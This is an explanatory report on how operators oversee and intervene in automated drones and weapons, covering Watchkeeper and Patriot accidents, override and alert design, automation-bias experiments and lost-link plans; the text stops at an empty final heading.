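Watchkeeper's landing system can abort an approach by itself, and the crew has overrides, including one called Master Override. No crew member can take full control of this aircraft, despite what that name suggests. If an override suppresses an automatic abort, the computer keeps flying the landing with one fewer check that can trigger an abort. If the computer's estimate of height or position is wrong, the crew may have just switched off the check that might have caught the error.

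An override control should show which protections it removes and what the automation will keep doing. This follows from how the aircraft divides control between crew and computer, and it holds whatever caused WK006 to crash.

A different problem arose with WK050 at Aberporth in Wales on 13 June 2018. Forces News (2019) described the findings after the Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report under freedom-of-information law. The ministry withheld some of a contractor's technical details, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine the computer's landing logic.

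WK050 touched down beyond its planned point, and the computer did not detect the landing. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the system aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing point, near a school.

The automatic abort made sense for an aircraft that was still flying and running out of runway. Cutting the engine would have made sense on the ground, but a few seconds later the same command left the aircraft in the air without power and with very little height. If it glided ten metres forward for each metre it sank, it could travel only about 120 metres, which left little choice about where it came down.

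The lesson from WK050 is to show the operator what flight state the automation is acting on, especially when the right command depends on it. For example, a message beside the engine control could read "not landed, climbing for another attempt". An operator who had seen the wheels touch the runway would then know that this was wrong and what the aircraft was about to do.

Better messages help only if the operator has time to read them. Janes reported that, after inquiries into two other Watchkeeper crashes, both in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised the "disproportionate level of complexity" that crews had to deal with.

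### One step or two

At both Nogales and Aberporth, an input from the ground stopped an engine in flight. Designers can make such accidents less likely by guarding a control, for instance with a cover the operator has to lift or a second button to confirm the order. But if an operator has six seconds to abort a weapon, a guard that adds a second and a half takes up a quarter of that time.

How heavily to guard a control depends on whether accidental use or late use would do more harm. Pressing "hold" by mistake wastes a little fuel, so one press should be enough. Cutting the engine by mistake can destroy the aircraft, so a guard is justified even if it adds some delay. An accidental weapon abort usually means a second attempt, while a late one may kill somebody, which is a reason to keep its guard as light as possible.

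Software could add a guard only when it is needed, for example by requiring confirmation of an engine cut in the air but not on the ground. However, such a guard is least reliable when the automation is wrong about the aircraft's state. On WK050, the computer had not registered the landing, so it would have required confirmation while the aircraft was still on the runway, when cutting the engine was the right thing to do.

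Designers could also give operators a milder control than a full stop. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, so they let a process continue even when they have doubts about it. Herrmann uses "intervenability" to mean that a system lets people change its behaviour temporarily without shutting it down.

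Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they need. For a drone inspecting a building, they might look like this:

1. Pause the inspection until a crane has moved.
2. Fly past the crane by hand, then hand back control.
3. Raise the minimum distance from the wall for the rest of this flight.
4. Try a different distance and watch whether the pictures are still sharp enough.
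5. Set a lower speed for this afternoon, when the forecast is for wind.
6. Delay several drones together, allowing for the effect of each delay on the others.

The interface also has to show when an intervention starts and ends, let the operator begin and undo it quickly, and keep a record of it. Herrmann wants operators to be able to correct one part of the automation at a time. For example, if a dirty camera is causing the trouble, the operator should be able to discount its data without changing the steering.

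Under this scheme, the automation always takes over again after a set time or event. Herrmann's example is the automatic braking system in lorries. Some drivers switch it off near motorway slip roads, where it can brake unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system briefly would solve that problem.

Automatic resumption suits a survey drone but would be dangerous for a weapon. If an abort lapsed after 60 seconds, an operator busy with another aircraft could find that the attack had restarted. Refusals should therefore stay in force on armed aircraft, while approvals should expire.

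Herrmann derived the six levels by analysis and has not tested them. No complete interface of this kind existed to test, and the problems it is meant for are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Few alerts or many

An alert can be too vague to be useful, like the single warning tone at Nogales, or it can sound in the wrong place. Donmez and colleagues describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite navigation lost its signal. The alarm sounded briefly in the chart room, where the officer on watch could not hear it. A small indicator stayed on among other information on the display, but nobody in the crew noticed it during the voyage.

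Adding alerts can overload the operator. If each of six drones raises ten alerts during a 20-minute search and the operator spends 20 seconds on each alert, the alerts take up all 20 minutes. Raising the alert threshold reduces the number of alerts, but some of the suppressed ones would have been about real problems.

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) used two confidence thresholds in a simulated search for missing people. When the image-recognition software was highly confident that it had found someone, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. When it was less confident, the drone kept scanning around the object and sent an alert that would time out. If closer scanning did not raise the confidence, the drone dismissed the alert. The operator therefore spent time on uncertain sightings only when there was time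 to spare, but the drone could still dismiss a sighting of a real person.

Their main subject was an advising agent, a program that ranked the operator's possible next actions and recommended up to three, such as checking a sighting, dealing with a stuck drone or changing the search settings. The operator could ignore the advice.

Forty people took part, in two groups. The first group worked without the agent and supplied data to train it. Each member of the second group ran four six-drone searches, two with the agent and two without. With the agent, they found 20% more targets and scanned 26.2% more of the area. They also changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times per search instead of 2.25, mostly on the agent's advice.

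The result for the area is stronger than the one for targets. Barr and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement, and found a p-value of 0.04 for targets. A two-sided test would double this to 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-value for the area was 0.002, which would be below the cut-off with either test. Workload ratings were about the same with and without the agent.

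An early version of the display kept the drones' alerts and the agent's messages in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the drones and often missed important advice. The final version put everything in one list and used colour to show the source. But the agent needed a few seconds to update its ranking, and operators dealt with many sightings before it recommended them.

The score was the number of people found, and the operators mostly followed the agent's advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to bad advice, when automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it) would matter. An agent that is good at choosing the next sighting to check could still draw an operator's attention away from a drone about to hit a building.

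### One aircraft or the whole group

To step in, an operator of several drones has to notice a problem with one of them and select that drone. Zooming in helps with that drone but hides the others. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to ease this conflict in *FleetScape* with a mixed-reality headset that displays a miniature three-dimensional city in front of the operator. Small models show where the drones are, and a flat map and a status board appear beside the city.

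An early prototype automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the city model whenever the operator selected a drone, and then followed the drone. Pilots found they lost track of the wider mission, so the final version moved the view more gently. It also marked a drone under manual control in yellow on both the city model and the map, and showed the word "Manual" on the status board. The operator could fly only one drone by hand at a time. The others continued the inspection, returned home or held their position if they had a serious fault.

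Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, inspected five simulated buildings with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The experimenter paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The table shows the average results. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1, and higher workload ratings mean less spare mental capacity.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
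|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the fleet grew from five drones to ten, the pilots still had a fair idea of how the mission was going, but they knew much less about which drones were in trouble, and an operator needs to know that to step in. Total output nearly doubled, from about 198 inspection points to 382, so measuring output alone would not have shown this loss of awareness.

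Output per drone may have dropped at 15 drones because there were too few points to inspect, which is a simpler explanation than pilot overload. The buildings had 532 inspection points. If each counted once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 points, however well the pilot managed them.

Xu and colleagues regard five to ten drones as the practical range. One pilot was comfortable with five, thought ten was "pushing it" and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The real limit may be lower where links are slow or drones less reliable. The study had only six pilots and no conventional display for comparison, so it cannot show whether the miniature city helped.

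Pilots also had trouble selecting moving drones when the display was crowded, and had to find them on the status board instead. This would be a serious weakness in an emergency. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, and giving orders to a whole group.

Group commands save time, but the display has to show which aircraft carried them out. If each of 20 drones has a 99% chance of carrying out a command to hold, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one group command in five would leave at least one drone still moving. The display could show a message such as "19 of 20 holding, drone 7 not responding" and open the controls for drone 7 when the operator selects it. Before the operator sends a command, the display should also mark which aircraft it will reach, so that an order meant for one drone does not stop the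 whole group.

### Scoring an interface

Designers need a way to find such faults before they cause an accident. Test pilots have long used the Cooper-Harper scale, a flowchart that leads to a score from 1 to 10, to rate how an aircraft handles. Donmez and colleagues adapted it for the displays of unmanned vehicles. Immediately after using a display, the operator answers up to three questions about whether the task can be completed safely, whether the display helps, and whether it supports changes of plan. The answers lead to a group of ratings, and the operator picks the one whose description fits best.

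| Rating | Verdict | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | None |
| 2 | Acceptable | Minor matters of preference |
| 3 | Deserves improvement | The operator cannot adjust the decision aid |
| 4 | Deserves improvement | The display leaves out alternatives, consequences or uncertainty |
| 5 | Needs improvement | Acting takes too many steps, or there are too few controls to act in time |
| 6 | Needs improvement | The operator has to piece together scattered information |
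| 7 | Needs improvement | The display does not highlight what changed while the operator was busy elsewhere |
| 8 | Needs improvement | Clutter distracts the operator, or alerts fail to attract attention in time |
| 9 | Must be redesigned | Controls are confusing or easy to misuse |
| 10 | Must be redesigned | Essential information is missing, hidden or too slow to find |

A control that is easy to misuse scores 9, which is worse than the 5 given to one that is slow to use. This is reasonable for replanning a route. But if an abort has to work within six seconds, a control that takes seven is useless and deserves a much worse rating than 5.

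Sixty students tested an earlier version of the scale after 15 minutes with either one simulated drone or four ground robots. Those who made few or no mistakes with the display had about six times the odds of giving it a better rating. This suggests that the scale reflects real difficulty, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Of the 57 who found faults, 86% said the scale helped, but 43% of all participants found some of its language too technical. Donmez and colleagues did not compare it with other methods, such as an expert's review.

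They also tried a version of the questionnaire worded for the particular mission. Nine participants who used it to assess the ground robots reported that it was hard to send a robot to the right spot. Nobody who used the general version reported this major flaw. The wording of a questionnaire can therefore affect which faults people notice.

Other methods rely less on the operator's opinion. In *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang gave each of 48 people one of three versions of a drone interface: standard, easier to use or deliberately worse. Zhang measured their heart activity and blinking, asked them to rate their workload and tested their knowledge of the system's state. The easier version produced the lowest workload and was less affected when the drone flew faster. Scores from a detailed evaluation checklist, the Modified GEDIS-UAV,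 helped predict workload, so designers could use it to compare versions before recruiting anyone to test them.

All these methods can miss a fault that appears only in an unusual situation. The Predator B that crashed near Nogales was on its 118th flight. Someone who flew it for 15 minutes from the first console might have rated the controls highly, and would have had no reason to touch the lever on the second. To find that fault, a test would have to freeze the first console without warning, leave the second console's lever in its usual middle position, and see what the pilot did next.

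## Whether operators step in when they should

Even with a clear display, a working abort button and time to use it, an operator may let a bad attack go ahead, or stop a good one. Suppose a drone's software has marked a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and the drone will attack in 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can fail in four ways:

- **Not noticing.** The vehicle is a tractor, but the operator is busy with another screen and never looks.
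- **Noticing too late.** The operator spots the plough behind the tractor when an abort can no longer work.
- **Trusting the machine wrongly.** The operator thinks it looks like a tractor, reads the label "launcher" and lets the attack go ahead.
- **Overriding a machine that was right.** The vehicle is a launcher, but the operator takes it for a tractor and vetoes the attack.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. An operator ordered to veto whenever in doubt will block more strikes on real launchers as well as on tractors mistaken for them.

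Automation bias, or unchecked trust in a machine, can lead people to act on wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Loss of vigilance is a decline in the ability to spot rare events during a long watch. Automation bias and loss of vigilance can occur separately, since an attentive operator may still believe a wrong label.

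### Hours with little to do

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two competing explanations for why vigilance fades. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and real control stations may not resemble these displays. Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns an active controller into a monitor, which makes a decline more likely however good the display is.

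In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants' ability to sustain attention declined over the session, but their reaction times to system-generated events generally got shorter, perhaps through practice. Measuring only those reaction times would not have revealed the decline in attention.

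Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That may be enough when the system alerts the operator and can wait for a response. But if a danger appears without an alert and the operator has six seconds to act, an operator who glances at the right screen once a minute will see it in time about one time in ten.

People often miss changes that nothing alerts them to. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes in an automated aid's mode. In another, pilots caught about 30% of changes that should have made them revise their flight plan. People monitoring video from a drone and a ground robot also tended to miss target icons moving on a map, especially when the robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment.

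An automatic protection can also fail without warning. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people search for armed ships from a simulated aircraft that avoided the ships' weapons by itself. In a few crowded scenes, the software could not find a safe path and did not alert the participant, and the aircraft flew into weapons range. It took damage unless the participant rerouted it by hand.

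In the crowded scenes, 44.4% of participants passed a question about the situation when the protection was on, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer clear of the ships themselves. But the two conditions used different questions. One asked for the number of red targets and the other for the emptiest quarter of the search area, so the second may have been harder.

### Stepping in too late or too soon

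An operator who steps in early may interrupt an aircraft that was about to recover, but one who waits has to take over in a worse situation, with less time to understand it.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when operators step in to help a simulated ground robot exploring four tunnels. All 27 participants watched the same recordings and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earliest. The 11 intermediate and five experienced operators waited until closer to the planned failure, and the robot explored more ground after their help. After novices' help, the robot did not do significantly better than when left alone.

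In one tunnel, the robot covered more ground without human help than with it. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few participants caught this. Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

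The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. There were only five experienced operators, and the analysis seems to treat the 108 missions as independent, although each person did four. Waiting also does little harm in a tunnel, where a stuck robot stays put, whereas a diving munition gets closer to its target while the operator waits.

### Consent compared with veto

One way to prevent unnoticed mistakes is to make the machine wait for approval. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested this in 2002 with one, two or four simulated drones. Participants worked by hand, under consent (the machine acts only if they approve) or under veto (it acts unless they stop it), and the decision aid was either perfect or 95% reliable. According to Chen and colleagues, participants under consent destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their drones survived most often. Participants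 understood the situation best under consent and worst under veto. With the 95% reliable aid, however, consent took more work than veto because participants double-checked the aid's suggestions.

Ruff and colleagues did not get the same result in 2004, when the aid proposed new routes and identified targets. Consent did not significantly improve performance, and participants hardly used the aid in any condition. Under veto, their workload rose with time pressure, although the researchers had expected veto to reduce it. The case for consent is therefore weaker than the 2002 results alone suggest.

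An operator's approval of a plan also doesn't prove that they checked it. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which pilots under time pressure often failed to detect conflicts before approving a plan, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined what people do when a machine contradicts them. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

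| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice was worthless, so participants would have done best to ignore it. But they did not know that, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes that has a good reason to switch, but participants were wrong to credit the robot with an ability they had never seen it show. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task does not resemble real military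 threat detection, so the percentages may not carry over to combat.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, seems to point the other way. None of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But people's explanations of their choices can differ from what swayed them. People facing a moral dilemma also have something to reason about, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image.

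In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people's background in AI affects whether they defer to it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could switch answers. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

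However, the curve includes switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, so people with the most background might have been harder to mislead or just more reluctant to change their answers.

Kahn and colleagues separated the two in a newer version of the experiment. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. They used only the easier rounds, in which careful people could check the answer. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice, they used a statistical model to estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

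Training may explain the gap, but the cadets differed in other ways too. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores and for background in AI, but it cannot isolate the effect of military training.

The rates in these experiments range from 8% to about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which about half the participants followed an automated system's wrong diagnosis of a fault while doing other tasks. The rates most likely vary so much because the machine was easier to check in some experiments than in others. West Point's cadets could compare its answer with a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had nothing to look at again.

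### Refusing a machine that is right

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets refused correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and members of the public in 45.1%. If so, the cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice.

The true rate of refusal is probably much lower. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having refused good advice.

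Other evidence shows that people do reject better machines. Chen and colleagues describe participants who knew that a target-detection aid was more accurate than they were, yet 84% of them still tended to underuse it. False alarms also make people less willing to act on alerts. When a generally reliable aid makes a few obvious mistakes, such as missing a target in plain view, people tend to stop using it.

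In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly rejected that identification.

### A thousand proposed attacks

Even a fairly good operator makes many mistaken vetoes when the software is rarely wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator vetoes 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The operator then makes 6 correct vetoes and about 50 mistaken ones.

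- Of the 10 wrong attacks, the operator stops 6 and lets 4 go ahead.
- Of the 990 right attacks, the operator blocks 5%, or about 50.
- The operator therefore makes about 56 vetoes, and 6 of them are right, or roughly one in nine.

A commander who reviews the vetoes will find about eight mistaken vetoes for every correct one, and may press the operator to veto less often. The four wrong attacks that went ahead won't appear in the review. How much the 50 blocked attacks matter depends on the weapon. A loitering munition can often circle and try again, but a ship that fails to fire at 50 incoming missiles may sink.

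The next table shows what happens when one of the two rates changes.

| Wrong attacks vetoed | Right attacks vetoed | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Right attacks blocked | Vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 1 in 9 |
| 80% | 5% | 2 | 50 | 1 in 7 |
| 20% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 1 in 26 |
| 60% | 1% | 4 | 10 | 3 in 8 |

An operator's record, measured by how often their vetoes are right, hardly improves when they catch more of the wrong attacks, even though doing so saves lives. Making fewer mistaken vetoes improves it a great deal but leaves the number of wrong attacks unchanged. A commander who judges operators by this record therefore rewards them mainly for avoiding mistaken vetoes, when preventing wrong attacks matters more.

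Operators catch fewer of the machine's errors when they see only the sensor pictures that caused them. Suppose that 980 of the 1,000 pictures are clear and 20 are murky, and that nine of the machine's ten errors come from the murky ones. Suppose also that the operator judges 95% of the clear pictures correctly, but only 30% of the murky ones. The operator is then right about 94% of the time overall, but catches fewer than four of the machine's ten errors (on average, 0.95 of the one clear case and 2.7 of the nine murky ones).

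The pictures a machine gets wrong include a large share of those that would mislead anyone, so an operator's score on ordinary pictures overstates how many of the machine's errors the operator will catch.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is ground-based, but its crews supervise automation much as drone operators do. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's consent to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

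On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. One contributory factor was a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the radar with a signal that the jet was friendly. As a result, neither the battery's software nor its crew had that signal to help them identify the jet.

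John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders afterwards left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the two accidents killed three people.

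The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This was mode confusion, as at Nogales. Ruff and Calhoun also found it in simulated drone control, where operators did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation. At the battalion, the launchers needed a person to act, but the firing software did not.

Hawley blames the Army for naively trusting the system and failing to prepare its crews to supervise it. The general in charge asked how crews could be vigilant when a shift was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

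A setting other than automatic mode might have prevented both accidents, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley had warned for years against using automatic mode for ordinary aircraft, because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. But the United States and its allies soon controlled the sky, so a larger share of what the radars detected was friendly. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles (18%) hit friendly aircraft, compared with 1% in the example of 1,000 attacks.

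### Which remedies have evidence

Training has the most support. Chen and colleagues cite research in which practice scenarios with feedback on performance helped people judge an aid more accurately and made them less likely to reject one they knew was better. The West Point results are consistent with this but do not prove it. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Still, training cannot make up for a confusing control station. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

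Practice failures are wrong recommendations that instructors deliberately include in drills. The main evidence for them is a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In Agbeyibor's simulator, participants who saw the protection fail trusted it less afterwards, but the researchers did not test whether they became better at spotting the next failure. Instructors should probably make the planted errors subtle and also show crews the machine's overall record, since obvious mistakes can discourage people from using a good aid.

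There are strong reasons to expect a second information source to help, but little direct evidence that it does. A radio call from the aircraft, a flight plan or a camera at another angle can reveal an error that the first sensor does not show, if it does not share the same fault. Patriot's standby rule gave crews another chance to check, but no new information. Checking a second source also takes time, so it suits a circling munition better than a diving one.

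Some designers want operators to commit to an answer, or give reasons, before they see the machine's. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which people who decided first tended to stick to their own judgment, even when the aid was better. People who saw the aid's answer together with the scene relied on it too much. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most of them changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer seems to help only if people have a sound basis for it.

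Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing people to deliberate before they receive the advice, or showing it only on request. The experiment they cite for such measures was about planning healthy meals. An operator with six seconds to abort an attack has no time to write down reasons, but one selecting a target for a circling drone might have time.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. These reminders seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not for those who could concentrate for long periods. Most of Jiang's participants wanted the robot to ask for help, but this works only when the robot can detect that it has a problem, which it would not do if its software had confidently mistaken a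 tractor for a launcher.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

An army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case for not terminating the engagement. The board found that there had been enough evidence to do so after the missile launched. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board was reasoning from hindsight, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

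The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. Automation takes over most of the control, but a person stays formally in charge. After an accident, investigators look for the last person who could have stopped it, even if that person had little chance to do so. An override button can therefore shift blame from the manufacturer to the operator even if it hardly ever works in time.

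Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) also traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to earlier choices about software by procurement officials and contractors. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service.

The reply is that operators make real mistakes, and the system's design does not excuse all of them. Kahn and colleagues regard over-reliance on a decision aid as human error rather than a fault of the aid, unless official procedures tell operators to follow it uncritically. An operator who expects no blame also has less reason to check the aid's advice. If the Vincennes crew did reject a correct identification, blaming only the system's complexity would hide their part in 290 deaths. Inquiries also do not always single out one person, as the British findings on the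 Tornado show.

Elish's argument is strongest when the operator lacked the time, information or training to do better, which describes both Patriot crews fairly well. It is weaker when the operator had all three and did not use them. In the example of 1,000 attacks, an operator who checks every one still lets four wrong attacks through. An organisation that has measured this catch rate and deploys the weapon anyway has accepted those four in advance, and should be held responsible for them. If the operator had stopped looking at the screen, the operator would share the blame.

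## Intervention when the data link fails or is attacked

An operator who has spotted a mistake cannot stop it if the command never reaches the aircraft. Losing the link has the same effect as the operator doing nothing. An aircraft that needs the operator's consent waits, while one that acts unless the operator vetoes it goes ahead. What happens next depends on instructions that the crew or the manufacturer had stored on board.

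### From silence to a stored plan

An aircraft can detect a lost link only by the absence of messages. The ground station therefore sends a short message at regular intervals, even when the operator has no orders to give, and the aircraft restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer runs out, the aircraft treats the link as lost.

A longer timer gives fewer false alarms, but if the link is really lost, the drone flies for longer with nobody able to redirect it. Suppose the station sends one message a second and one in ten fails to arrive, at random. A three-second timer would then falsely signal a lost link about three times an hour, and a five-second timer about once every 30 hours. Real gaps come in clusters, because a hill blocks many messages in a row. With a timer of half a minute, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 600 metres before the timer ran out.

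Once the timer has run out, the aircraft usually waits a little longer in case the link recovers by itself. It may switch to a second radio or climb above terrain that blocks the signal. If the link is still down, the aircraft follows its stored plan, which is normally to hold, return, land or end the flight.

The operator can lose contact with the aircraft while the aircraft still detects a working link. If only the downlink fails, routine messages still reach the aircraft, so its lost-link timer never runs out and it continues the mission while the operator looks at a frozen picture. The operator can order it home without being able to see its response, or stop transmitting so that the timer runs out and the aircraft follows its stored lost-link plan. These plans are usually designed for an aircraft with nothing else wrong. The pilot at Nogales had the transmitter shut down to trigger the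 plan, but it began with a climb, which the aircraft could not make because its engine was off.

### Why each plan can be wrong

| Stored plan | When it suits | How it can go wrong | Added problem with a weapon aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The gap is likely to be short | The aircraft circles behind the hill that blocks the link until its fuel runs out | The weapon stays above whoever is below |
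| Return | There is enough fuel and a clear path | A headwind is too strong, or the ship it left has moved | A weapon in an unknown state flies towards the crew |
| Land | The crew has surveyed open ground nearby | People have since arrived there | A stranger may reach the weapon first |
| End the flight | The aircraft is about to leave its permitted area | The link might have come back a second later | The warhead may survive the crash |

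A drone that returns home when it loses its link may run out of battery on the way if it has to fly into the wind. For example, a drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a tailwind of 5 metres per second covers six kilometres in five minutes, but the flight back takes ten. If it loses its link at the far end with eight minutes of battery left, it will come down 1.2 kilometres short of home, at an unplanned location. A better plan would keep comparing the remaining charge with the charge needed to get back, and switch to a nearer landing site in time.

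Crews can combine the options into a sequence, such as continuing for 30 seconds, climbing, circling for five minutes, and then returning home if the battery allows. They also have to update the plan during the flight, since a field that was empty at noon may have a football match on it at three.

Interference that cuts one drone's link can cut others at the same time. If ten drones have the same lost-link plan, all ten will head for the same point at the same height, so each needs its own return height or arrival time.

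Civil aviation rules generally make the operator plan for a lost link before takeoff, in more detail when the flight puts more people at risk. A typical plan covers what the aircraft will do without a link, where it may come down and who will tell air traffic control. European Union product rules require many small drones to regain a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft can transmit transponder code 7400 to show controllers that it has lost its link. Controllers can clear other traffic from a route they know about, so following a mediocre plan exactly may be safer than having the aircraft work out a clever one in flight.

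### Ending the flight on purpose

A flight termination system ends the flight when everything else has failed. On larger aircraft it is often separate from the autopilot, with its own receiver and battery.

Keeping the termination system separate from the main controls can make it much less likely that both fail on the same flight. Suppose the main controls fail on one flight in 100, and the termination system fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000. But if the two systems share a battery, and a dead battery causes half of the main failures, both fail on at least one flight in 200.

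A separate receiver also adds another link that can fail, and designers have to decide what the aircraft should do when that link loses its signal. If signal loss triggers termination, a short gap destroys a healthy aircraft. If it does not, an aircraft that nobody controls may fly on. Automatic termination is easy to justify over an empty test range but hard to justify over a town.

Alternatively, the system can track its own position and end the flight only when the aircraft is about to cross a boundary. It has to act early enough for the wreckage to land inside the boundary. The quadcopter that travels 75 metres as it falls from 120 metres would have to cut its power at least 75 metres before the boundary, and further back if the wind is blowing towards the boundary.

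### Losing the link during an attack

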